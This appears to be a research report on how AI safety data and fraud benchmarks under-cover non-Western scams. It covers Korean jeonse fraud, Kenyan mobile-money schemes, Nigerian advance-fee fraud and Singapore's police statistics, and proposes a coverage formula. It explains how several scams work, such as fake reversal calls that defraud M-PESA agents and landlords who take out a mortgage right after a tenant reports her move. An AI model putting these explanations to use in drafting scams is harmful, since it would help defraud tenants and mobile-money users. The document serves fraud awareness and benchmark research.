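Korea's public property register shows mortgages, so a careful tenant can often find the earlier loan. But some claims will not be there when she looks. Her own protection begins only at midnight after she reports her move. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Shifts Focus to Preventing Jeonse Fraud* describes landlords who exploit this delay by taking out a mortgage immediately after the tenant reports her move. The bank's claim then ranks ahead of hers, even if the register showed nothing wrong that morning.

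Earlier tenants' deposits are another problem, since the law protects leases that are not recorded in the property register. A prospective tenant needs the landlord's consent to ask the local office about other deposits in the building.

In another version, the owner transfers ownership of a flat to a trust company as security for a loan, then rents it out without the company's permission. Unlike the landlord in the hidden-mortgage version, he has no right to let the flat. Park also describes landlords who lease one home to several tenants.

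In March 2026, the government announced that it would make a tenant's protection start when she reports her move, and would combine the scattered records in an app. SBS Star's *App Service to Provide 'Jeonse Fraud Risk' Information to Launch in September* says that in June the ministry was still working on the first change. Once the new rule takes effect, a model that learned the old one will give outdated advice about the day when tenants are most exposed.

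Korean tenants' rule of thumb is to add the deposit to any debts that rank ahead of it and compare the total with what the home would sell for. In the example, the total is 130 percent of the value. A deposit close to the sale price is a warning even without a mortgage, but it is too common to prove fraud. The Asia Business Daily reports that 815 of 3,858 new jeonse contracts for Seoul "villas" (low-rise blocks of flats) in the first half of 2022 had deposits above 90 percent of the sale price, and in 593 the deposit equalled or exceeded it.

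An outsider is likely to look for the rental scam familiar from American and British warnings, in which the flat doesn't exist or the advertiser has no connection to it. The usual advice is to visit the flat and meet the landlord before paying, but a jeonse victim may have done both. Kim, a 25-year-old whose story appears in The Korea Times' *‘Jeonse’ scams trap tenants in housing rental crisis* (2025), had lived in her Incheon flat for two years when she learned from a court notice that it was going to auction. She had put in ₩50 million of her own savings and ₩30 million from a friend.

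Using an estate agent may not protect tenants either. In November 2026, Seoul police referred six people for prosecution over the deposits of 33 tenants, worth about ₩4.1 billion, according to 이데일리's *보증금만 '41억'…전세사기 손잡은 아빠와 아들* (2026). The police accuse the landlord and the agent of working together.

The fraud exploits people's hope of living rent-free while saving for a home, which is credible because millions have done it safely. Most victims have modest savings. The government had recognised 42,039 cases by November 6, 2026 (최, 2026, *전세사기피해자 480건 추가 인정…누적 4만2039건*). The deposit was ₩200 million or less in about 86 percent of them, and only 13 percent involved apartments, the large blocks whose prices are easiest to compare.

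A tenant can lose her deposit without any fraud. When prices fall, an honest landlord may find that the next tenant's deposit is smaller than the one he has to repay. The "villa king" Nam Heon-gi, who defrauded 820 renters of ₩58.9 billion, also depended on new deposits, which he used to buy more homes until the market weakened. An honest landlord who has run short of money and a dishonest one can look identical to the tenant until the end. A model asked about a lease can therefore tell the tenant who would be paid first and how much would be left for her, but it shouldn't try to decide whether the landlord is a criminal.

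The right advice may also depend on the tenant's nationality. *Foreign victims shut out of Korea's 'jeonse' fraud relief efforts* (Park, 2026) reports that foreign residents are excluded from some relief measures even after the government has recognised them as victims. A model trained on Korean news about the relief could wrongly reassure a Chinese tenant in Ansan if its training data didn't cover these exclusions.

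### Mobile money and family in Kenya

Kenyan frauds often imitate much smaller and more frequent transactions. M-PESA, a service of the telephone company Safaricom, lets people send money by phone without a bank account and exchange it for cash at local agents. It has 34 million customers, according to *Easy Come, Easy Go* (Doğan, Gilbert and Kotut, 2025), which reports a survey of 73 Kenyans about the scams they had encountered. Messages that imitated M-PESA notices were the most common, with 32 reports, followed by prize draws with 19 and loan offers with 13.

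People sometimes mistype a number and send money to a stranger, and Safaricom can reverse such transfers. Fraudsters exploit this with a scam that Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, call "erroneous contact". Someone claims to have sent the victim money by accident and asks her to send it back. She never received any, so the money she sends is her own.

The table covers this fraud and four others that depend on everyday uses of mobile money.

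| Fraud | Lawful practice it imitates | Lever | What a Kenyan would check | What an outsider may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money "sent by mistake" | Returning a misdirected transfer | Honesty towards a stranger | Whether the notice came from M-PESA's official sender and the balance really changed | Safaricom can reverse a real mistake, so the recipient need not send anything |
| Reversal at an agent's shop | Getting help from customer care | Deference to the company | Whether Safaricom ever sends customers to an agent for this (it doesn't) | The agent is the one who loses money |
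| School expenses | Sending a child at boarding school money for supplies or the bus | Kinship duty | Whether the child or the school really asked, using a number the parent already has | A small sum paid to a teacher's phone can be perfectly normal |
| New account for the rent | Paying rent by phone | Fear of falling behind | What the building's caretaker says | A text message may be a normal way to learn of such a change |
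| Loan offer | Safaricom's overdraft, Fuliza, and other phone loans | Need, hope of easy money | The lender's official channel, and whether the terms are believable | Genuine lenders also operate by phone |

The agent fraud is the hardest of these to recognise with the usual check for whether someone is trying to take the user's money. Safaricom's *Fake reversal instructions* explains that the caller poses as customer care, sends a customer to the nearest agent, and then uses the customer's number to defraud the agent. The customer may have no money at stake, and her role is to make the caller look genuine. A model that checks only for risks to her savings could tell her that the errand is harmless.

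The school-expenses fraud is easier to understand from abroad, since parents in Britain and Australia also get messages from strangers who pretend to be their children. In Kenya, the request seems ordinary because boarding schools are widespread, and a mother may expect to hear from her child only now and then, perhaps through somebody else's phone. One message in the survey asked for 1,950 shillings, or about $15, for exam supplies. That is much less than the sums people associate with family-emergency fraud, which probably makes the request more believable.

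Some Kenyans also use checks that a foreign fraud guide is unlikely to suggest. One survey respondent tested someone who claimed to be an acquaintance by asking for his home name, a traditional name used in his community. A stranger with a leaked list of names and phone numbers would be unlikely to know it.

General warnings are a poor substitute for local knowledge. Kubilay and colleagues showed 1,000 Kenyans real messages, some fraudulent and some official, and gave half of them common tips halfway through, such as to watch for spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN. People who had read the tips caught more of the scams but also rejected more of the genuine messages. They were no better overall at telling the two apart, but they became more confident. The tips helped only people with more education or more experience of digital finance. Some official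 messages contain the features that the tips warn against, so a model that relied on the same general signs, without information about Kenyan payments, might also reject genuine messages.

Outsiders can also find it hard to tell an honest savings club from a fraud. People in many African, Asian and Caribbean communities use rotating savings clubs. In one of these clubs, ten members might each pay in $100 a month, with a different member taking the whole $1,000 each month. After ten months, everyone has paid and received $1,000. Members trust each other to keep paying after their own turn, and the shame of letting friends down discourages them from stopping. A pyramid scheme can pose as such a club but promise each member more than she pays in, which it can do only by recruiting others. A member would notice that the promised payouts exceed the contributions. An outsider who sees friends pooling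 cash and one of them taking $1,000 may suspect the honest club as well.

### Yahoo-Yahoo and the place a fraud comes from

West African advance-fee fraud suggests that safety training does not necessarily miss a fraud because it comes from outside the West. The offender promises a large sum, such as an inheritance or a share of a secret transfer, and asks the victim to pay a fee first. Nigerians call it "419", after a section of their criminal code, and call online fraud "Yahoo-Yahoo", after the email service that early offenders used. "Yahoo-Yahoo" now also covers romance fraud and various other schemes.

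Few frauds are as closely associated with one region as the advance-fee letter is with Nigeria, and hardly any are better documented in English. Offenders wrote in English to people in the United States and Britain, who complained to their own police, posted the letters online and made jokes about Nigerian princes. A language model trained on the English-language internet has almost certainly seen hundreds of examples, and developers are unlikely to have forgotten about them. The basic trick came from elsewhere. In the nineteenth century, swindlers were already writing to strangers about a rich prisoner in Spain who needed money to get out of jail.

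Some Yahoo-Yahoo offenders pay for rituals that they believe will make victims obey, a practice that Nigerians call "Yahoo Plus". Criminologists need to understand this practice to explain how people enter the trade and why they stay in it. An American who receives one of the emails doesn't need to know about the rituals to recognize the fraud, because they change nothing in the message. Local details help with recognition only if they reach the victim, and Yahoo-Yahoo aimed at foreigners imitates the victims' world more than the offenders'.

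*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) describes romance-and-investment scams run from compounds in Southeast Asia, with victims in Asia, North America and Europe. These scams often open with a text supposedly sent to a wrong number, which resembles the Kenyan "erroneous contact". An American model developer has good reason to know about this fraud, even though it is run from abroad, because some of its victims are American.

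The location of the victims is therefore a better guide to coverage than the location of the offenders, but the language of written accounts also matters. Jeonse fraud has its victims in Korea, and most of the detail about it is in Korean. Many of Kenya's fraudulent messages are in English, but this helps only if they end up in a collection that developers use, and few people outside the country have reason to collect them. Kubilay and colleagues had to assemble their examples from Twitter posts and a Kenyan Facebook group, whose members sent in 922 messages.

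Academic reviews can have the same gap. For *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses*, Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues (2026) selected 119 papers on fraud by text message and included only papers written in English. They also found that the available collections of messages are often limited in size and diversity.

"Yahoo-Yahoo" is also too broad a label to show whether a test covers Nigerian fraud. Nigerians are victims as well as offenders. For example, a market trader in Lagos may hand over goods after seeing a forged notice of a bank transfer. This fraud depends on how Nigerian banks notify their customers, and foreigners are much less likely to have written about it than about inheritance letters. A test could include fifty inheritance letters and nothing that would help the trader recognize a forged notice.

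One-sided training data can also cause false alarms. If most of the messages about Nigerian money transfers in a model's training data are fraudulent, the model may learn to treat the country itself as a warning sign. A Nigerian student who writes to a foreign university about paying her fees could then be mistaken for a fraudster. Adding honest Nigerian messages to the training data would be a better remedy than removing the fraudulent ones.

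### Are people more susceptible, or only more exposed?

All these frauds exploit motives such as kinship duty, deference or hope of gain. People everywhere may respond to much the same motives, and the frauds may differ because opportunities do. Tenants in France, however trusting, cannot lose a jeonse deposit because they do not pay one. If each motive instead works best in a particular culture, so that Kenyans give way to family requests and Koreans to the promise of a home, safety data for each country should concentrate on the motives that its people find hardest to resist.

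The ages of the Korean victims suggest that opportunity matters more than gullibility in jeonse fraud. According to Park's explainer, 76 percent of recognised jeonse victims are under 40, whereas the victims in the best-known Indian fake-police cases were in their seventies and eighties. Young Koreans are not obviously more gullible than their grandparents, but they are more likely to be renting a first home with limited savings, which exposes them to this fraud.

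Evidence from Kenya supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Most research on who falls for scams comes from rich Western countries, so Kubilay and colleagues tested whether its findings held in Kenya. Women and people with less experience of digital finance were worse at telling scams from genuine messages, which the researchers describe as similar to the Western results. This similarity is some evidence against the idea that each country needs its own psychology of fraud. But recognising a scam message in a survey is different from refusing a real request that seems to come from one's daughter, and the study did not compare levers or test people in a second country.

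Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can You Spot a Scam?* reports that participants correctly classified an average of 8.6 of the 12 messages. Eight of the messages were scams, so a person who called everything a scam would have scored 8. The researchers also chose messages that were hard to classify, so comparing 8.6 with a score from an easier American test would not show that Kenyans are worse at spotting scams.

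Reports of how often people encounter scams are even weaker evidence of susceptibility. Olage (2025), in *Kenya’s Mobile Money Boom Faces Threat from Sophisticated Scams*, describes a World Bank study of ten African countries in which nearly half of Kenyan mobile users had received at least one scam attempt in a year. Only Tanzania had more scam activity. Most users spotted the attempts. These figures show that Kenyans are exposed to a lot of fraud, as one would expect where almost everybody can send money from a phone.

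Surveys may undercount scam attempts against people who don't recognize them. In an earlier survey that Kubilay and colleagues cite, 68 percent of digital finance users with higher education said that scammers had contacted them in the past six months, against 50 percent of those with secondary schooling or less. Scammers may prefer educated people, or less educated people may receive just as many attempts but notice or report fewer of them. Anyone who reads the lower figure as lower risk could overlook the people who most need help.

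Differences in the types of fraud are a little more suggestive. Doğan and colleagues found no romance fraud and no appeals from a supposed woman in distress among their Kenyan reports, while earlier studies in Pakistan had found both, as well as frauds that imitated a government welfare programme. Pakistanis may respond more to such appeals, but the difference could also come from the Kenyan sample, which was small, and younger and better educated than Kenyans in general. Fraudsters may also have more scripts for sale in one place than in the other. The welfare fraud needs no psychological explanation, because it requires a welfare programme that people hope to receive money from.

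So the evidence clearly supports differences in opportunity, but it is still unclear whether people in different countries are more susceptible to particular levers. Based on Pritom and colleagues' review, one reason may be that research on who falls for fraudulent texts has concentrated on demographic and behavioural factors, and few studies follow people over time or check the results against real behaviour. An experiment on levers would have to show people in several countries the same request for money, presented as a child's school expenses, an official's order or a prize. Each version would have to be adapted to each country so that it was equally believable everywhere. This would be especially difficult for the school-expenses version, since parents whose children live at home can easily check it.

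## What national fraud reports count and how to measure coverage with them

Singapore's police statistics are a good starting point for measuring a coverage gap because they are unusually detailed. Twice a year, the police publish the number of cases and the money lost for each common type of scam. The figures depend on who complains, how the police classify the complaint and when they publish. A test can look fairly complete or very incomplete depending on which figures one uses.

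### How a complaint becomes a statistic

Singapore's figures are based on scams that victims report. The police assign each case to a type, which can be difficult because many scams fit more than one.

Suppose a caller claims to work for an insurance company and asks a woman about a policy she has never heard of. If he tells her to transfer money to cancel it, the Singapore Police Force calls this an insurance services scam. If he passes her on to a fake official who accuses her of money laundering, it is a government officials impersonation scam. But if the fake official gets her to reveal her banking password, it matches a variant that the police list under phishing. Online shopping scams are also split across categories. A buyer who pays for a phone that never arrives is a victim of an e-commerce scam, while a seller who enters her card details on a fake payment page is a victim of phishing.

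The police count a cryptocurrency loss only when cryptocurrency leaves the victim's own account or wallet. If she sends dollars from her bank to a fake cryptocurrency platform, they count it as an ordinary loss. "Recovered" money is money the police have frozen in the accounts of scammers or mules, and the victim may not have gotten it back.

The police published the figures for January to June 2026 on August 26, less than two months after the period ended. Victims of investment scams often discover the fraud only when they try to withdraw their profits, so some who had already lost money probably didn't know it yet. The police later revise the figures, sometimes by a lot.

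### The commonest scams and the costliest

The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 16,821 scam cases and about S$410.6 million in losses for the first half of 2026. The table lists the ten most common scam types, plus business email compromise, in which someone poses as a supplier or senior colleague and diverts a company's payment.

| Type | Cases | Rank by cases | Losses (S$ million) | Rank by losses | Average loss (S$) |
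|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce | 3,865 | 1 | 8.3 | 7 | 2,160 |
| Phishing | 3,104 | 2 | 9.6 | 5 | 3,108 |
| Investment | 2,256 | 3 | 169.8 | 1 | 75,267 |
| Job | 2,247 | 4 | 34.9 | 4 | 15,534 |
| Government officials impersonation | 1,363 | 5 | 90.8 | 2 | 66,643 |
| Social media impersonation | 587 | 6 | 3.9 | 8 | 6,698 |
| Sexual services | 478 | 7 | 1.5 | 10 | 3,156 |
| Loan | 384 | 8 | 2.1 | 9 | 5,518 |
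| Internet love | 373 | 9 | 8.4 | 6 | 22,709 |
| Fake friend call | 353 | 10 | 0.8 | 11 | 2,319 |
| Business email compromise | 262 | below 10 | 57.3 | 3 | about 219,000 |

The ranks by losses below fifth place apply only among these eleven types, because the police do not give losses for every smaller type.

The rankings by cases and by losses differ widely. E-commerce scams made up 23 percent of the cases but only 2 percent of the losses. Many were fairly small, such as the 605 cases that involved Pokémon cards. Business email compromise cost more than every other type except investment scams and official impersonation, but it isn't in the police's top-ten table, which ranks types by cases.

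A few very large losses account for most of the money. The median loss was S$1,350, while the average was about S$24,400. In the first half of 2025, the 5.1 percent of cases with losses of at least S$100,000 made up 68.9 percent of the money lost, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025). A single victim can change the trend for smaller scam types. Losses from social media impersonation rose by 71.3 percent in the first half of 2026, but they would have fallen without one victim who lost about S$2.1 million of the S$3.9 million total.

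### Complaints and police cases in India

Manur mentions a figure "doing the rounds" in India of 2.81 million cyber fraud complaints in 2025, against only about 55,000 first information reports (FIRs), the documents Indian police use to open a case.

About 2 percent of India's cybercrime complaints in 2025 became police cases, though the exact numbers are uncertain. The Free Press Journal's *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025* reports more than 2.4 million complaints, and Telangana Today (2026) reports 49,620 FIRs for cybercrime. The Mainstream's *Low FIR conversion rate raises concerns as cybercrime complaints surge in India* gives a lower provisional rate for 2025, 1.4 percent, down from 2.9 percent in 2024. The national helpline also took 32.4 million calls in 2025, though many people presumably rang more than once.

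The victims in this gap reported the fraud, but the police did not open a case. The gap is therefore not evidence of under-reporting, although people often cite it as such. Neither count includes victims who told nobody, and the Indian figures don't show how many there are.

The cases that police open are a poor sample of the complaints. Telangana, a state in southern India, accounted for less than 4 percent of the country's complaints in 2025 (91,369) but 44 percent of the FIRs (21,639). Its police opened a case for roughly one complaint in four, compared with about one in eighty in the rest of the country. A list of typical Indian frauds compiled from police cases would therefore give far too much weight to frauds reported in Telangana.

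It would also favour large frauds. Telangana's police opened a case for 78 percent of fraud complaints with losses above ₹7.5 million (about $86,000). ThePrint reports that 18 states and territories now open a case automatically when the loss exceeds a threshold that each sets. This should help victims of large frauds but could make small frauds even harder to see in the statistics. In Delhi, which uses the automatic system, Amar Ujala's *दिल्ली में साइबर ठगी की 10 हजार शिकायतें* (2026) reports more than 10,000 complaints but only 522 cases.

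### When the categories change

Japan's National Police Agency began to track fake-police fraud separately in 2025, according to Manur. Such a change can affect the counts in older categories, as local tables show. Shiga Prefecture's *特殊詐欺被害状況* (2026) has separate columns for fake-police fraud and *ore-ore* ("it's me") fraud. From January to July 2025, the prefecture counted 89 fake-police cases and one *ore-ore* case. In the same months of 2026, it provisionally counted 118 fake-police cases and 25 *ore-ore* cases.

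The prefecture still describes *ore-ore* fraud as callers posing as relatives, police officers or lawyers, so a fake policeman who demands money to settle a son's car accident could be counted in either category. Many fake-police calls presumably counted as *ore-ore* fraud before the split. Anyone who followed only the older category would conclude that this kind of impersonation had nearly disappeared from Shiga in 2025.

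Smaller changes in how scams are classified are easier to miss. In their 2025 figures, Singapore's police grouped calls from a supposed phone company with scams involving fake Chinese officials. In 2026, they moved some of these calls to the larger group, in which the final caller poses as a Singaporean official, and widened the smaller group to cover all foreign law enforcement. The smaller group's share of official-impersonation cases fell from 8.3 percent in 2025 to 5.8 percent in the first half of 2026, but the new definitions may explain part of that fall.

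Sometimes the fraud itself is new. In Singapore's insurance services scam, the caller tells the victim that she has an insurance package or an expiring trial subscription and will have to pay for it unless she cancels. To cancel it, the caller says, she must give personal details and "verify" herself by transferring money, which he promises to refund. The Star's *Singapore police warn of new insurance services scam with over S$21mil lost* (2025) notes that this type was not in the police's 2024 annual brief. In the first half of 2025, it ranked seventh by number of cases, with 791, and fifth by losses, with S$21.3 million.

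The scam then faded almost as quickly. The police counted 1,003 cases for the whole of 2025, which leaves about 200 for the second half. In the first half of 2026 it dropped out of the top ten, so it must have had fewer than 353 cases. A developer who based a test on the 2024 brief would have missed the scam, and one who began collecting examples when the police published their warning in August 2025 would have finished after most of the cases had occurred. The script is less new than the category. For years Americans have received fake antivirus renewal notices that work in much the same way, and a model trained on those might well have recognised the Singaporean version.

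### Why S$456.4 million became S$500.2 million

In August 2025, Singapore's police reported losses of S$456.4 million for the first half of that year. A year later, they reported S$500.2 million for the same six months, 9.6 percent more, and did not explain the difference.

The police had explained an earlier revision. According to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025), the total for the first half of 2024 rose from S$385.6 million to S$522.4 million because the police had reclassified cases. Reclassification may also partly explain the revision for 2025, but it can't easily explain all of it, because the number of cases hardly changed, falling from 19,665 to 19,644. Reclassification would have had to replace small cases with a few very large ones.

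Comparing the two briefs by type gives a better clue.

| First half of 2025 | First published (S$ million) | A year later (S$ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 145.4 | 178.9 | +33.5 |
| Government officials impersonation | 126.5 | 132.9 | +6.4 |
| Job | 59.0 | 64.0 | +5.0 |
| Phishing | 30.4 | 30.0 | −0.4 |
| All scams | 456.4 | 500.2 | +43.8 |
| Of which cryptocurrency | 81.6 | 114.9 | +33.3 |

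Investment scams account for about three quarters of the increase, and cryptocurrency losses rose by almost exactly the same amount. The police leave out cryptocurrency losses when the victim cannot give details of the transactions. The most likely explanation, though this is a guess, is that some victims were already in the count and the police found out only later how much cryptocurrency they had lost. The two increases may come from partly different cases, since investment scams made up only 38.4 percent of the cases with cryptocurrency transactions in 2025.

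Revisions can also lower a figure. BusinessToday's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$334.5 million from Jan-Jun 2023* (2023) gives the first figure for that period, which the police later cut to S$309.4 million.

These changes matter most for trends. The first figures for 2025 showed losses falling 12.6 percent from the year before, but the revised figures show a fall of 4.3 percent. The police now report a further fall of 17.9 percent in the first half of 2026, but this compares a new figure with a year-old one that has since been revised upward. If the 2026 figure also rises by 9.6 percent, the fall will shrink to about 10 percent.

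### Countries with less to go on

Few countries publish anything as detailed as Singapore's briefs, though the United States comes fairly close. The FBI's annual report, the source of the American fake-police figures, counts complaints that people file online and gives losses by type. The crime survey in England and Wales asks a sample of people about fraud, including fraud they didn't report, which Singapore's briefs don't cover. It has repeatedly found that most victims never go to the police.

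Elsewhere, the categories are often the main obstacle. The South African Banking Risk Information Centre, which the country's banks set up, divides digital fraud by channel, such as banking apps and online banking. These categories are useful to a bank but don't show whether the customer thought she was talking to a policeman or a new employer. In Brazil, the Brazilian Forum on Public Security collects police records of *estelionato*, the criminal code's term for fraud by deception. The term covers everything from a fake prize to a message from a cloned WhatsApp account, so the national total is little help in identifying scripts.

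Kenya seems to have no public national count of frauds by type and money lost. Its Communications Authority publishes quarterly figures on cyber threats, but most of the threats counted are attacks that monitoring systems detect on networks, and the figures do not show how many people sent money to a fraudster. Surveys like those in the previous section are the best available substitute.

### Calculating coverage

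Given a count of frauds by type, the coverage of a test is the sum, over all types, of each type's share multiplied by whether the test includes it:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here wᵢ is fraud type i's share of all cases or of all losses, and xᵢ is 1 if the test includes that type and 0 if it doesn't. A test that includes every type scores 100 percent.

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play scammers and victims in English and Chinese. They took their ten fraud types from a list published by China's Ministry of Public Security, so their test does not centre on Western fraud. The test is a good example because Singapore has close ties to China and many Chinese speakers, but its police, banks and shopping sites are different.

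The table matches Singapore's types with theirs. I count a match only if the offender plays essentially the same role in both.

| Singapore type | Closest type in the dialogue study | Included? | Share of cases | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce | None for goods that never arrive | No | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| Phishing | Partial overlap with two types | No | 18.5% | 2.3% |
| Investment | Fake investment | Yes | 13.4% | 41.4% |
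| Job | Fake task rebates | Yes | 13.4% | 8.5% |
| Government officials impersonation | Fake police or government officer | Yes | 8.1% | 22.1% |
| Social media impersonation | Impersonation of acquaintance | Yes | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Sexual services | None | No | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Loan | Fake loan officer | Yes | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Internet love | Online romance scam | Yes | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Fake friend call | Impersonation of acquaintance | Yes | 2.1% | 0.2% |
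| Business email compromise | None | No | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| All other types | Unknown | No | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| **Coverage** | | | **45.0%** | **75.7%** |

The test covers less than half of Singapore's scams by number of cases, but three quarters by losses. Investment scams alone account for more than half of the covered losses. The gap comes mostly from e-commerce scams and phishing, which are common but involve small losses per case.

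The score by cases also depends heavily on the matching. Singapore's phishing cases include fake courier messages about undelivered parcels, and the dialogue study has a fake logistics agent. Its fake customer service agent asks for verification codes and card numbers, as a phisher would. Counting all phishing as included raises coverage by cases to 63.4 percent, while coverage by losses rises only to 78.0 percent. Counting all of it is too generous, because 2,670 of Singapore's 6,264 phishing cases in 2025 began with a social media advertisement, and many of those victims probably never talked to anyone. A more lenient tester might also include e-commerce scams, on the grounds that the study's fake in-game trader resembles a seller of Pokémon cards who never delivers. Coverage would then reach 86.4 percent by cases and 80.0 percent by losses. A coverage score is therefore hard to interpret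 unless the tester also publishes the matches.

The flaws in the police figures have a fairly small effect on measured coverage. For the first half of 2025, the revision of losses from S$456.4 million to S$500.2 million raises coverage by losses from 76.4 to 78.8 percent. This calculation leaves out social media impersonation, for which the first brief gave no figure. Missing the insurance services scam would have lowered a test's coverage by about 4 points by cases and 5 by losses.

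Under-reporting can change the score only if victims of some types of fraud report less often than others, because equal under-reporting leaves the shares the same. If e-commerce victims were half as likely to report as everyone else, the true ratio of e-commerce cases to other cases would be twice the reported ratio, and coverage by cases would fall from 45.0 to 36.6 percent. Such a gap seems plausible, since someone who has lost S$50 on a trading card may not bother to tell the police.

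Coverage can also change while the test stays the same. In the revised figures for the first half of 2025, the same ten types covered 48.4 percent of cases and 79.3 percent of losses. A year later, e-commerce scams and business email compromise had grown, and both shares were more than three percentage points lower.

Whether to use cases or losses depends on what the test is for. Losses are a reasonable measure of the damage a model could help an offender do, although they give more weight to victims who had more money to lose. For testing whether a model recognizes fraud, the number of people who might ask about each type matters more. Case counts are an imperfect guide to that number because most cases come from people who failed to check in time. Singapore's anti-scam helpline takes around 500 calls a day, and about 84 percent of its callers have wanted to know whether something was a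 scam. Counting those questions by type of fraud would probably give the best weights for a recognition test.

A national score can also hide differences between groups of victims. Among Singaporean victims aged 19 and below, 45.6 percent fell for e-commerce scams and 16.1 percent for phishing. The ten types include neither, so they cover at most 38 percent of the cases in that age group.

For Kenya, the survey of 73 people described earlier allows a rough version of the calculation. The dialogue study includes only one of the survey's three most common scam types, loan offers, which made up 13 of the 64 reports for those three types, or 20 percent. The survey is far too small for a reliable estimate, and it counts scams that people encountered rather than money they lost. Still, the study's list of frauds, which fits Singapore moderately well, seems to fit Kenya much worse.

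### Why a high score can hide missing local detail

The formula gives full credit for a fraud type even if the test contains none of the details a local victim would meet. The dialogue study leaves out many such details because Yuan and colleagues, for safety, told the model playing the scammer to replace account numbers, amounts, links and codes with placeholders. Their sample prompt also uses placeholders for the names of the logistics company and the app. Some Chinese detail remains, since the fake customer service agent tries to move the conversation to WeChat or QQ. A scammer would be more likely to contact a Singaporean victim on WhatsApp or Telegram.

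Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their source may introduce a regional bias, but argue that the underlying methods of persuasion, such as authority and urgency, probably generalise. That is a fair defence of a study about how scam conversations develop. It helps less in judging whether a model can tell a Singaporean bank's real call from a fake one, because authority and urgency can appear in both.

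The basic formula can overstate coverage when a type has more than one variant. In the first half of 2026, the final caller posed as a Singaporean official in 94.2 percent of Singapore's official-impersonation cases and as a foreign law enforcement officer in the other 5.8 percent. A test containing only callers posing as Chinese police would still get credit for the whole type. If it got credit only for the smaller variant, coverage by cases would fall from 45.0 to 37.3 percent. Coverage by losses would fall from 75.7 to about 55 percent, assuming the average loss is the same in both variants.

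A tester could keep dividing types this way, but the coverage score would fall with each division because no test contains every bank, app and excuse. If every fraud had its own type, coverage would be close to zero. Two tests are therefore comparable only if they use the same categories, and a country whose police publish more detailed types will tend to look worse covered than one whose police record only "fraud".

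Dividing a fraud type makes sense where the local detail changes what the model should tell the user. Scams in which a fake Chinese policeman calls a student in Singapore need their own category, because the right advice depends on how the police work in both countries. Pokémon card scams can share a category with concert ticket scams, because the advice about paying a stranger in advance is the same.

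## How far safety data and tests centre on English and Western fraud

Calculating a coverage score requires knowing what a dataset or test contains. Leading developers do not publish their safety training data, so outsiders cannot work out how much Singaporean or Kenyan fraud it includes. They have to rely on usage policies, system cards, published tests and open datasets, none of which shows this directly.

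A usage policy that bans all fraud reveals little about which frauds are missing from safety data and tests. A system card lists the tests a developer ran, but only in as much detail as the developer chose to give. The totals in the card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, don't show whether any of the Hindi requests described an Indian fraud. Published tests and open datasets are more useful because researchers can read the individual items. Developers may also have unpublished material, however, so if the public items mostly cover English and Western fraud, that supports the claim that other frauds are omitted but doesn't prove it.

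### Safety research by language and by harm

English dominates published safety research, according to *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. All came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language technology. English received about ten times as much attention as Chinese, and the gap between English and other languages grew over the period. The paper also found that few developers reported any multilingual safety training, though practice may have changed since May 2025.

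The survey searched for papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. About 28 percent of the matches were false positives, and the filter would have missed a study of fraudulent text messages whose abstract used neither word. The result therefore describes research labelled as safety research. The survey also counted papers by language, so a paper on Nigerian fraud in English would count towards the English total.

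Mustafa and Wu (2026) also looked at harms in a later review, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*. They scored 37 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), 27 of which test safety, from 0 to 2 on nine aspects of their design. For local harm categories, a benchmark got 0 if it applied a Western list of harms everywhere, 1 if it added local harms to a Western list, and 2 if it derived its categories locally. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, twelve scored 0, eight scored 1 and seven scored 2, for an average of 0.81.

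One researcher assigned all the scores, and a second rescored 12 of the benchmarks without seeing the first scores. The two gave exactly the same score only 51 percent of the time, so small differences in score may not be reliable. Agreement was much better on local harm categories than on all but one of the other aspects, so the finding about those categories, which matters most here, is among the more reliable.

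Fraud had no score of its own, so a benchmark can get full marks for local harms without covering fraud. AfriHate and BengaliMoralBench both scored 2. AfriHate contains about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, but they concern hate speech, while BengaliMoralBench covers everyday ethics, such as how to behave during a power cut. The Indonesian benchmark IndoSafety comes closer to covering fraud, since one of its seven local categories is supernatural belief, which a seller of ritual cures might exploit.

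Many of the benchmarks began in English. MultiJail consists of 315 English prompts translated into nine other languages. PolyGuard, a training set for safety classifiers, has 1.91 million samples, 77 percent of which are machine translations of English material. CultureGuard also replaces American details with local ones, such as a Social Security number with an Aadhaar number. Mustafa and Wu give it only 1 point out of 6 for cultural grounding, because the underlying list of harms stays Western. However, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes CultureGuard as culturally grounded and notes that native speakers validated it.

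Both descriptions are partly right for fraud. Replacing the number would turn an American fake-official call into a fairly convincing Indian one, because the two frauds have nearly the same steps. The same method would never produce jeonse fraud, because there is no comparable American lease to start from. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that translated English benchmarks don't sufficiently represent harms rooted in a culture, and that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than other regions' languages.

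Safety datasets that include many languages can still cover any one of them poorly. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets separately for Hausa, Swahili and French. They found that some material its creators called native-authored was machine-translated from English, and that some nominally separate datasets reused the same raw text. One project translated the same kind of material into Hausa and Swahili by the same steps, but while the Swahili comfortably passed the project's own quality threshold, the Hausa fell below it.

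The audit tracked hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation, but not fraud. Onuoha and colleagues found a well-made fraud test in Swahili, but they treated it as a boundary case and left it out of the main analysis. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means someone could fill every gap they found without adding any examples of fraud.

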